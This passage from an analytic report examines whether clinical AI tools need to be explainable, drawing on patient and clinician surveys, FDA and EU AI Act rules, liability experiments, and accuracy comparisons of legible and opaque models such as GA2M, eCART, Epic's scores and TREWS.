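The Danish survey is good evidence that the public would give up something for an explanation, but weaker evidence that people want tools that are legible in the strict sense. A physician's explanation of a diagnosis is not a complete record of how she reached it, so an opaque tool with a convincing added explanation might satisfy many of these respondents.

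The range of options cannot explain every result. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) compares the juries with a survey of dermatology patients. That survey did offer an AI that performed worse than the average dermatologist, and patients still gave explainability more weight (26.6%) than diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). But the survey offered explainability at five levels and accuracy at three, and features with more levels tend to gain weight in surveys of this kind. At the lowest level of explainability, the AI did not explain its assessments, and a clinical trial had also failed to show that it looked at biologically relevant structures. A patient who rejected that option may have wanted evidence that the tool worked.

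The 115 dermatologists in the same survey reversed the patients' order, giving accuracy 33% of the weight and explainability 20%. Even so, 48% of them and 42% of the patients considered an AI unacceptable if neither doctor nor patient could follow its assessment. Someone can value accuracy more overall and still refuse a tool that isn't legible enough.

People tend to show more support for explanations when asked about their comfort than when made to choose between systems. Hekler and Buettner cite a study by Benda and colleagues in which 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable AI that was more than 98% accurate. When its accuracy was 90%, the share rose to 76.6%. But a patient can be uneasy about the more accurate system and still choose it, as people do with surgery.

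### What clinicians choose

Clinicians also ask for explanations when they don't have to give anything up for them. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), more than 87% of participants agreed it was important to know how much each input contributed to a model's output. The mathematics behind the model mattered less to them, and knowing the model's uncertainty drew the most "strongly agree" answers.

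People give accuracy more weight in choice experiments, which make them trade one feature against another. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 such experiments published up to March 2026. In ten, respondents could weigh explainability against effectiveness, the review's category for accuracy and similar measures. Effectiveness came first in eight of the ten, and responsibility came first in the other two, the Danish and Singaporean surveys. Explainability came first only in a South African experiment that did not include effectiveness.

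Three of the ten experiments involved people who would use the tools at work: 91 American primary care providers, 66 American radiologists and 82 Australian radiation oncology professionals. The Australian experiment dates from 2025 and the others from 2021 and 2022. All three groups ranked effectiveness first, and none ranked explainability last. The samples are small, but no group of clinicians in the review ranked explainability above accuracy. However, 362 clinicians in Ghana ranked accuracy last and the way they would interact with the app first.

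In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 UK clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They defined explainability strictly, as the ability to understand every step an algorithm takes to produce its output. Most of the clinicians said they did not need this as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. The researchers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm themselves, so they had little reason to favour this answer. One clinician, who worked in emergency medicine, said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less." Another compared the software to clinical judgement, which also relies on instinct.

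The clinicians did like a display that coloured the relevant part of the trace. Looking at that part themselves helps them check the output even if they know nothing about the calculation behind it. The few who wanted explainable algorithms mentioned trust, knowing an algorithm's weaknesses, and showing patients that doctors understand their machines.

Guaranteed accuracy is a demanding condition. These clinicians did not trust their current ECG software, and several had learned early in their careers to ignore its readings. Hekler and Buettner cite an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised in the United States, of which only 22 had evidence from a randomised controlled trial. A doctor offered an opaque tool with little evidence behind it may reasonably ask to see its reasoning, because she has little else to judge it by. If that is why she asks, a good trial in her own hospital might satisfy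 her better than an explanation would. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reports the same argument from opponents of mandatory explanations, who hold that clinicians do not need a detailed account of each output if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable.

Clinicians have the best reason to want an explanation when they disagree with the tool. Some experts interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* (2025) described explanations as necessary because physicians and algorithms can reach conflicting conclusions. One said that a physician would be very hard to convince if an opaque algorithm's prediction went against clinical intuition. Two others thought explainability was overrated. A choice experiment measures which tool someone would adopt in general, so it can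 easily miss a need that arises only occasionally, when doctor and tool disagree.

### The American test of independent review

Hospitals and software companies have a further reason to ask for explanations, because the law sometimes rewards them. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January by the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the regulator's current interpretation. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria in it come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

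1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's details or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

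A developer who meets the criteria avoids the requirements for devices, which can include FDA review before sale. That gives the developer a commercial reason to show the basis of a recommendation, whether or not doctors find it useful.

However, the incentive is stronger for some tools than for others. Software that analyses a head scan or an ECG waveform fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however clearly it shows the basis for its output. This includes many of the best-known opaque tools, which work on images. Legibility matters more for tools that use information such as a patient's history and occasional vital signs, because the FDA says that measurements of this kind, taken at separate points in time, generally do not count as a "pattern".

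The fourth criterion does not require a tool to be legible in the strict sense either. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. A doctor could have all of this and still be unable to work out why the tool gave one patient a high score.

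Professionals also need time to review a tool's advice. According to a second analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can independently review its advice. A warning that requires action within minutes should therefore be less likely to pass this test than a suggestion that a doctor can consider overnight.

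The exemption may be applied more loosely than its wording suggests. Hekler and Buettner list the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used predictor of sepsis, as exempt decision support that needed no review before it reached the market. They also describe it as a "black box" that gives a risk score without explanation. Their classification is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion, but if it is right, the exemption does not reliably favour tools whose reasoning doctors can inspect.

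### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law puts the emphasis on the person doing the overseeing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to Hekler and Buettner, these include most AI used in health care. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

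- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These duties resemble the conditions for effective oversight in the first section, and none of them requires the overseer to follow the system's computation. A radiologist could meet most of them with an opaque model if she knew which kinds of scan it misreads and could overrule it. Article 13, as Hekler and Buettner summarise it, requires the instructions for use to describe the system's accuracy, its known risks, its performance for particular groups of patients and any technical means it has for explaining its outputs.

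The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that need outside safety certification, including many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices as of December 2026.

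### How jurors judge the doctor

A doctor who uses AI may also worry about being sued, and so want a tool whose advice she can explain in court. Two experiments tested how ordinary Americans would judge such a doctor.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. A doctor therefore cannot assume that rejecting an AI's nonstandard advice is legally safe.

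*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that flagged it, but only 50% did when the AI had missed it too. The result for lung cancer was in the same direction.

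Participants in both experiments read short cases, without the opposing experts or group discussion of a real trial. Still, the radiology study identifies a real legal risk for anyone who overrides a machine. If the machine was right, the log of its advice becomes evidence against the person who rejected it.

Neither experiment compared a legible tool with an opaque one, so the legal value of legibility is debatable. A legible tool could help the doctor's defence. If she can see that a score is high only because of a patient's long-standing condition, she can record that as her reason for rejecting the advice. But a legible tool could also help the patient's lawyer, who can point out that the correct reason was on the screen and the doctor ignored it. With an opaque tool, she can at least say that she couldn't tell why the alarm had sounded.

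### Four motives

People who ask for a legible tool may want it for at least four reasons, and each calls for something different from the tool.

For overseers who want to catch a tool's errors, legibility is only one possible means. The doctors who liked the coloured ECG trace could check the diagnosis against the trace, and the oncology experts wanted help when they and the algorithm disagreed. Overseers with this motive should be willing to switch to an opaque tool if its output is easier to check or it comes with a reliable list of its weaknesses. They should also lose interest in explanations that do not improve their decisions. Whether explanations do improve decisions is a question for experiments later on.

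A doctor who has to defend a decision later needs a reason that will satisfy a court or a manager, but that reason may be clinically poor, like the stock excuse many prescribers gave for overriding kidney alerts. A tool that makes it easy to record a plausible reason could therefore protect the doctor without protecting the patient. To test whether doctors want explanations for this protection, a hospital could offer them an opaque tool and promise to take the blame for its errors. If they then stopped asking for explanations, protection from blame was their main reason for wanting them.

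A company or hospital that must meet a legal requirement needs whatever documents the regulator accepts. Demand for explanations should therefore depend on which tools the law covers, so an American developer has more reason to explain a tool that works from patient records than one that reads scans. The developer may also stop at a description that satisfies the regulator, even if a doctor can't use it to find the tool's mistakes.

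Professional authority is the hardest motive to measure, because few people would give it as their reason. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that unexplained advice changes a physician's position as the decision-maker. Some of the ECG clinicians were uneasy about an AI that names a diagnosis, and one that instead drew attention to an abnormality would leave them more room for their own interpretation. Wanting to keep this authority need not be self-interested. The clinician may know things about the patient that the software does not, and the Danish public gave more weight to the physician's responsibility than to anything else. But a legible tool does not guarantee authority, since a nurse can follow every step of NEWS2 and still not be allowed to ignore a total of 7.

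## How much accuracy does a legible tool give up?

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, but they decided it was too risky to use on patients and instead chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why and test whether a newer kind of legible model can avoid this loss of accuracy.

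The researchers had also trained a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true of the patients in the records, although any doctor would find it absurd. Hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

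Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die. Of those with asthma, 20% would die at home, but intensive care reduces this to 6%. The records show only the 6%, so a model trained on them predicts that asthma patients are at lower risk than average. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to admit, it would send asthma patients home, where 20% would die. The model correctly predicts how many patients die under the usual care, but the hospital needs to know how many would die without that care.

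The researchers never saw the asthma pattern in the neural network itself, but they inferred that the network must have learned it because it had trained on the same kind of data. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining the network without asthma patients. They still decided against using the network because it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find its weight on asthma and change it.

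### The size of the sacrifice

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one pneumonia dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, so the network would rank about 86 of 100 such pairs correctly and logistic regression about 77. On another dataset, the network led by only about 0.02.

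Caruana and colleagues returned to this other dataset of 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM has a separate curve for each input. A patient's score is the sum of one value from each curve, and a standard formula converts it into a probability. Their preferred version, GA2M, also includes some pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view each pair's effect as a heat map.

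The scores are in log odds, where a total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, roughly the average in this dataset. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and average values for everything else, has a total of about −0.85, or a risk of about 30%. A doctor who thinks the model overstates the effect of fever can inspect the fever curve and dispute it.

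The table shows each model's AUC on this dataset and on a larger one, where the task was to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | Legible | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| **GAM** | Legible | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| **GA2M** | Legible | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| **Random forest** | Opaque | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| **LogitBoost (a boosting method)** | Opaque | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

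GA2M, the editable model, came first on pneumonia and finished 0.0002 behind the leader on readmission. The table leaves out the 1990s neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with GA2M. The accuracy gap nearly disappeared on these two tasks.

Much of logistic regression's deficit on pneumonia seems to have come from rounding. Medical experts had sorted each continuous measurement into bands for the model, such as ages 76 to 79 and 80 to 83. When Caruana and colleagues trained GA2M on the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression. Points scores such as NEWS2 also use bands, so that nurses can calculate them by hand. Bedside scores therefore lose some accuracy to hand calculation, which a hospital with a computer on the ward can avoid.

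### What the test scores leave out

GA2M also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but this time an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. Redrawing it takes medical judgement because the records contain little evidence about what happens to asthma patients who get no special care.

The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The 1990s researchers had missed these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that their rule-learning system produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nothing drew attention to them. The legible model was therefore a poor safeguard against the opaque one's mistakes, because it exposed only those that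 also appeared in its rules.

This makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. Researchers usually test a model on patients from the same records it learned from, and the asthma patients in the test set also survived because of intensive care, so a model that ranks them as low-risk scores better. Caruana (2022) makes this point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* and adds that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under the usual care. A doctor who deletes the asthma term may lower the AUC while making the tool safer for deciding whom to admit. When an opaque model beats a legible one by 0.02, some of that lead could come from patterns a doctor would want to remove.

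The same difficulty affects any tool that influences treatment. If a warning score works, staff rescue some of the patients it flags, and those patients then count as false alarms.

### Rudin's claim about structured data

Many people assume that legible tools are much less accurate than opaque ones. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary diagnostic tool that errs 2% of the time and explains nothing, and a physician who errs 15% of the time and can explain every decision. The paper also includes the usual chart of a trade-off between interpretability and performance, but later says the two are not necessarily in conflict when one considers the whole process of building a model.

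Cynthia Rudin, whose criticism of added explanations came up in the first section, holds a similar view. She argues that on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age, blood pressure or the number of previous admissions, complex models often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones once developers have prepared the data well.

One of her reasons is that developers usually look at a model's results, find problems in the data, and train it again. These problems are easier to find with a legible model, so it may end up more accurate even if it starts slightly behind. For example, the odd shape of the pneumonia model's heart-rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to a problem that an AUC would not have revealed. The dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled it had apparently treated that whole range as normal and entered zero for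 those patients, who made up 91% of the total.

Rudin also argues that many different models often perform about equally well on the same dataset, and that a large enough collection of good models probably includes a legible one. This is a reason to look for one, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well.

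Caruana and colleagues' results mostly support her, but the team helped develop GA2M and probably got better results from it than a typical hospital would. The neural network's 0.09 lead on the other pneumonia dataset is weaker evidence against her than it appears, because the legible model there was logistic regression, which also did worst on both tasks in the table. A better legible model might have closed some of the gap, but Caruana and colleagues do not report how GA2M would have done on that dataset.

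A more serious qualification is that the models become less legible as their accuracy catches up. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a diligent expert could read through in an afternoon, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many, and suggest showing the terms that matter most for each patient. With that many terms, the readmission model would fail Lipton's test from the first section, though it is still far easier to inspect and correct than a neural network. People who cite it as proof that legibility requires no loss of accuracy should say which kind of legibility they mean, since the model would be little help to a nurse who wants to retrace a score by hand.

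### Early warning scores head to head

The comparison of warning scores by Edelson and colleagues is a harder test of Rudin's claim, because it covers tools that hospitals actually buy. The first section described how eCART, the opaque model from AgileMD, beat NEWS. The other results matter just as much here. The researchers matched each score as closely as they could to the share of deteriorations that NEWS detects at its lower trigger of 5 points, then counted alerts over whole hospital stays:

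| Score | Type | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught (of 16,693) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **eCART** | Proprietary AI | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| **NEWS** | Points score | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| **Rothman Index** | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
| **Epic Deterioration Index** | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| **MEWS** | Points score | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

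Epic, whose record systems covered 48% of American acute hospital beds in 2022, makes the Epic Deterioration Index. The index raised alerts on 6,170 more stays than NEWS but caught 370 fewer deteriorations. At the higher threshold, half of all deteriorations came within about an hour of the index's first alert or with no alert, while the median warning time was 8 hours for NEWS and 11 hours for eCART. By these figures, a hospital that replaced NEWS with Epic's index would have lost both legibility and accuracy. The hospital would also have had trouble learning this beforehand, because Epic had not published the study in which it developed and validated the index.

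But legible tools aren't necessarily accurate either, since MEWS, an older points score, came last. The tools varied more in quality within each type than between types.

The result for Epic's index calls for some caution. Edelson and Churpek receive royalties on a patent for eCART, a competing tool. In two of three earlier studies at other universities, Epic's index appeared to do *better* than NEWS. One of these, at Vanderbilt, counted calls to the hospital's emergency response team as deteriorations. If staff made some of those calls because the index was high, the study would have overstated its accuracy. The study by Edelson and colleagues could have the opposite bias, because staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores and may have prevented some of the deteriorations these scores predicted. However, the results were similar at hospitals with and without mobile alerts to the emergency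 team, which makes a large bias less likely.

eCART leads NEWS by 0.066 on hospital wards, and the 2025 validation of eCART by Churpek and colleagues also ranked it above NEWS. The difference in legibility may not explain the whole lead, because eCART also uses dozens of additional inputs, including recent trends. Two of its most important inputs are the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest systolic blood pressure in the past 24 hours, and none of the other scores uses either. Trends also help it avoid false alarms about patients whose readings are abnormal but stable, such as those with long-standing atrial fibrillation.

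A points score could use such inputs too. A chart could award a point for the highest breathing rate of the day, and a nurse could still add up the total. Some of the 0.066 difference therefore comes from using only the current readings, and some comes from adding up points instead of using boosted trees, which handle missing values and combinations of inputs better. Edelson and colleagues did not separate the two effects, but researchers could do so by training a GA2M on all of eCART's inputs and comparing it with both scores. Until then, the ward scores neither confirm nor refute Rudin's claim, although they show that the legible tool most hospitals could adopt today is clearly less accurate than the best opaque one.

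### Images, free text and open-ended diagnosis

Rudin's claim depends on each input being meaningful by itself, and a single pixel of a chest X-ray is not. The pneumonia dataset includes X-ray findings, such as fluid around the lung or a collapsed lobe, but someone had to read the X-rays to record them. The legible model could compete with the opaque ones because a human had already done the part of the work that is hard to reduce to simple rules. If a hospital wants a tool to read the X-rays too, it will need something like a neural network.

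As a partial solution for images, Rudin has proposed a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of earlier ones and shows the user the match. A radiologist could judge whether the two patches look alike, but she could not follow how the network computed their similarity. The tool is therefore only partly legible in the sense used here.

Free text is difficult for the same reason. Developers can turn doctors' notes into counts, as Caruana and colleagues did with summaries of notes for the readmission model, but they lose whatever the counts leave out. Open-ended diagnosis is harder still, because a points score works when there is one outcome to predict and a fixed list of things to measure, while a diagnostician has thousands of possible answers and must choose what to ask next.

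Microsoft's MAI-DxO does this kind of work by coordinating language models that play a panel of doctors. The study of it appeared in *Science* in October 2026. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system receives a short summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time until it commits to an answer. Another program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case report and reveals each result on request, or makes up a realistic one if the report lacks it. A third program, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a scale of 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct. The test also adds up the cost of everything the system orders.

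Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in difficult cases*, reports that in a published study Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of hard cases, while general physicians working alone with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. The cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), used 304 of them.

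This difference of 47 percentage points is far larger than any in the comparisons of risk scores. But the study compared an opaque system with doctors and included no legible tool, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a legible diagnostic program would give up. It comes closer to measuring what a general physician gives up by refusing to use the system. However, as Sizov points out, specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such cases, and the study included neither. A physician who refuses the system's help would normally refer the patient to a specialist, so the real loss is probably smaller than 47 points.

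Hard published cases also leave out most of the patients who come to a clinic. Each of these patients had an illness worth writing up, so testing on these cases doesn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. False positives accumulate quickly when real problems are rare, as the section on alerts showed.

The result still fits other evidence. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model. The model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency department patients. In one case, it used the medical records to flag a history of lupus as a possible cause of the patient's symptoms, and this proved correct.

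The gap is also likely to grow. Sizov reports that much of MAI-DxO's improvement came from stronger underlying language models, with Microsoft's coordination of them adding more on top. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and newer models have since appeared. A points score does not improve when a better language model comes out. (Developers can train language models to give answers that others can check, but this has its own cost in accuracy, which a later section takes up.)

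### When the less accurate tool helps more patients

A tool's accuracy does patients no good if staff ignore it. Consider a hospital with 10,000 admissions, of which 300 deteriorate. It can choose between a legible score and an opaque model that raise the same number of alerts. All the inputs in this example are invented, including the shares of alerts that staff act on:

| | Legible score | Opaque model |
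|---|---|---|
| **Share of deteriorations flagged** | 55% | 70% |
| **Deteriorations flagged** | 165 | 210 |
| **Share of alerts staff act on** | 60% | 40% |
| **Patients helped** | 99 | 84 |

The opaque model flags 45 more of the patients who deteriorate, but staff help 15 fewer. For staff to help as many patients as they do with the legible tool, they would have to act on 99 of the opaque model's 210 correct alerts, or about 47%. More generally, the break-even uptake is the legible tool's uptake multiplied by the ratio of its detection rate to the opaque model's, here 60% × 55/70. The larger the gap in accuracy, the lower the break-even uptake.

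With the real counts from Edelson and colleagues, the same calculation leaves less room for staff to ignore eCART's alerts. At the higher threshold, NEWS caught 11,238 deteriorations and eCART caught 12,711. If staff acted on 60% of the correct NEWS alerts, they would need to act on 53% of the correct eCART alerts to help as many patients. At the lower threshold, the two tools caught almost the same number, so staff would need to act on the full 60%. eCART's advantage there is that it raises far fewer alerts, which helps patients only if staff use the time saved well or take the remaining alerts more seriously.

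Counting only the patients helped also ignores the work of responding to alerts. Suppose each tool in the invented example raises 1,000 alerts, and staff act on real and false alerts at the same rate. With the legible score, they respond to 600 alerts, 501 of them false, or about five false alarms for each patient helped. With the opaque model, they respond to 400, 316 of them false, or fewer than four for each patient helped. A ward short of nurses might reasonably prefer the opaque model even though it helps 15 fewer patients.

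The assumption that staff act on real and false alerts at equal rates may also be wrong. If staff could tell which of the opaque model's alerts were real, they might act on 55% of the real ones while still acting on only 40% overall. They would then help about 115 patients, more than with the legible score. The overall uptake rate therefore isn't enough to determine which tool is better.

The counts also don't show how many of these patients the staff had already noticed, which Edelson and colleagues say is unknown for all of the scores they compared. If nurses were already worried about most of the 165 patients whom the legible score flags, its alerts would add little, and the 45 extra patients flagged by the opaque model could account for most of the benefit of having a tool. The hospital would gain almost nothing from the additional accuracy if the staff had already noticed those 45 instead.

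## When do clinicians act on advice they cannot see into?

The example at the end of the previous section assumed that staff act on 60% of a legible score's alerts and 40% of an opaque model's. Real response rates vary far more. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies of decision support in which clinicians responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. In the paper's own study, clinicians responded to 89% of the alerts from a machine-learning model whose calculations they could not retrace. Opacity doesn't rule out a high response rate, so other factors must affect whether clinicians respond.

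### Three opaque tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Over ten months, they watched the radiologists work for more than 500 hours, took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses and carried out 33 interviews.

The radiologists worked in three departments, each with its own AI tool. In chest imaging, the tool circled possible lung nodules, small spots that can be cancer, on CT scans. In breast imaging, it marked areas of a mammogram that it classified as malignant. In children's imaging, it estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. All three tools used neural networks and gave no reasons for their results. Published studies had found that each performed about as well as radiologists.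 In every department, the radiologists made their own judgement before opening the tool's result, which differed from theirs more often than not.

Only the chest radiologists regularly used what the tool showed them. When it circled a spot they had not reported, they zoomed in and scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan to tell whether the spot was a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next, or a nodule, which ends abruptly. Before deciding, they also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and shape, and opened the patient's earlier scans to see whether it had grown. One radiologist, given three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognised two circled spots as normal bone protruding into the picture.

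Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices", although the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the AI. The tool was opaque, so they never learned why it had circled a spot, but they could check its output by using the skills they already had to judge whether there was a nodule there.

The chest radiologists thought checking was worth the extra time because they knew how easily they could miss a nodule behind a rib. When the tool failed to load for one of them, she messaged and then phoned the technician, and put the case aside while she waited. She said that "every now and then it picks up something real".

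The breast radiologists' tool also pointed to a place on an image, so they could have worked the same way. But each of them read more than 100 patients' images a day, at under three minutes a case. Many of the marks fell on things they had already seen and dismissed, such as scars or calcium deposits that had not changed in years. They usually glanced at a mark and moved on. They also didn't change their minds when the tool left a worrying area unmarked, because they would not cancel a biopsy over a missing mark.

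The bone-age radiologists had a different problem. They judged bone age by comparing a single X-ray with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age, and had nothing more to look at. The tool gave more precise answers than the textbook allows, such as "11 years 8 months". One radiologist put a boy's bone age at 8 or 9, then saw the tool's estimate of close to 10. She went back to the same X-ray and textbook to find out why, learned nothing new, and stayed with 8 or 9. She and her colleagues had found the task fairly easy before the tool arrived, so its main effect was to make them doubt themselves.

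The radiologists wondered whether the tool was relying on the wrist bones, which some of them trusted less than the fingers. A map of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the tool's estimate could have given them a clue. Researchers could already produce such maps, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Lebovitz and colleagues found no real difference between the departments in attitudes to AI, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. They suggest that three other things mattered: whether the tool could reduce the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she had, and how much other evidence she could consult. The study covered only three departments in one hospital, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The tools may also have differed in how many false marks they made on this hospital's patients, whatever the published studies found.

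Without the patients' long-term results, the researchers also could not determine whether the chest radiologists became more accurate. In one case, a breast radiologist had called a woman back for more imaging because of an area the tool had left unmarked, and a colleague judged the new images benign. Following the tool might have spared the woman a second visit, but the tool might have been right by luck.

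### Two sepsis warning systems

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals have bought many systems that try to predict sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the same company as the deterioration index that did poorly in the previous section, has drawn heavy criticism. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University, is the model with the 89% response rate.

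| | Epic, version 1 | Epic, version 2 | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Regression | Boosted trees | Machine learning |
| **Share of sepsis cases flagged** | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 82% |
| **Positive predictive value, per patient** | 12% | 13% to 26% | 25% |
| **Staff response** | 13% of alerts acknowledged at one health system | Not measured | 89% of alerts evaluated |

These figures come from different hospitals and different definitions of sepsis, so small gaps between them mean little.

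Epic released the first version in 2018. The 33% and 12% in the table come from research on admitted patients cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out that part of the problem was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises in response gives her no new information. In the opinion article *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when researchers excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a blood culture. The 13% response rate comes from another study cited by Mirugwe, who attributes it to workload and alert fatigue as well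 as the model's failings.

TREWS screened 469,419 visits to five hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020 and raised alerts on 31,591 of them. A doctor or advanced practice provider evaluated 89% of these alerts, 73% of them within three hours. To evaluate an alert, the clinician opened it and recorded whether the patient had sepsis. Clinicians could disagree with the alert, and they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the cases they evaluated.

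The counts show that clinicians were not confirming alerts automatically. They confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts for patients whose records later met the criteria for sepsis, compared with about a quarter of the rest. They lost some good advice by rejecting 29% of the alerts that the records later supported. They also confirmed sepsis in about 5,300 patients who never met the criteria. Some of these confirmations were probably over-reliance, but the criteria are imperfect, and early treatment may have stopped some patients from getting worse.

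Henry and colleagues examined which factors were associated with a quick response. Clinicians were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if they worked in the emergency department, and the increase was the same if they had recently dealt with another TREWS alert. They were less likely to respond that quickly after a day with many alerts. The patient's condition made little difference to whether they evaluated an alert, but it did affect their decision. They more often dismissed a correct alert when it came in the evening or at night, or when the patient lacked the usual symptoms. Dismissing alerts for patients without the usual symptoms limits how much the tool can add, because doctors most need a warning when the signs are not obvious.

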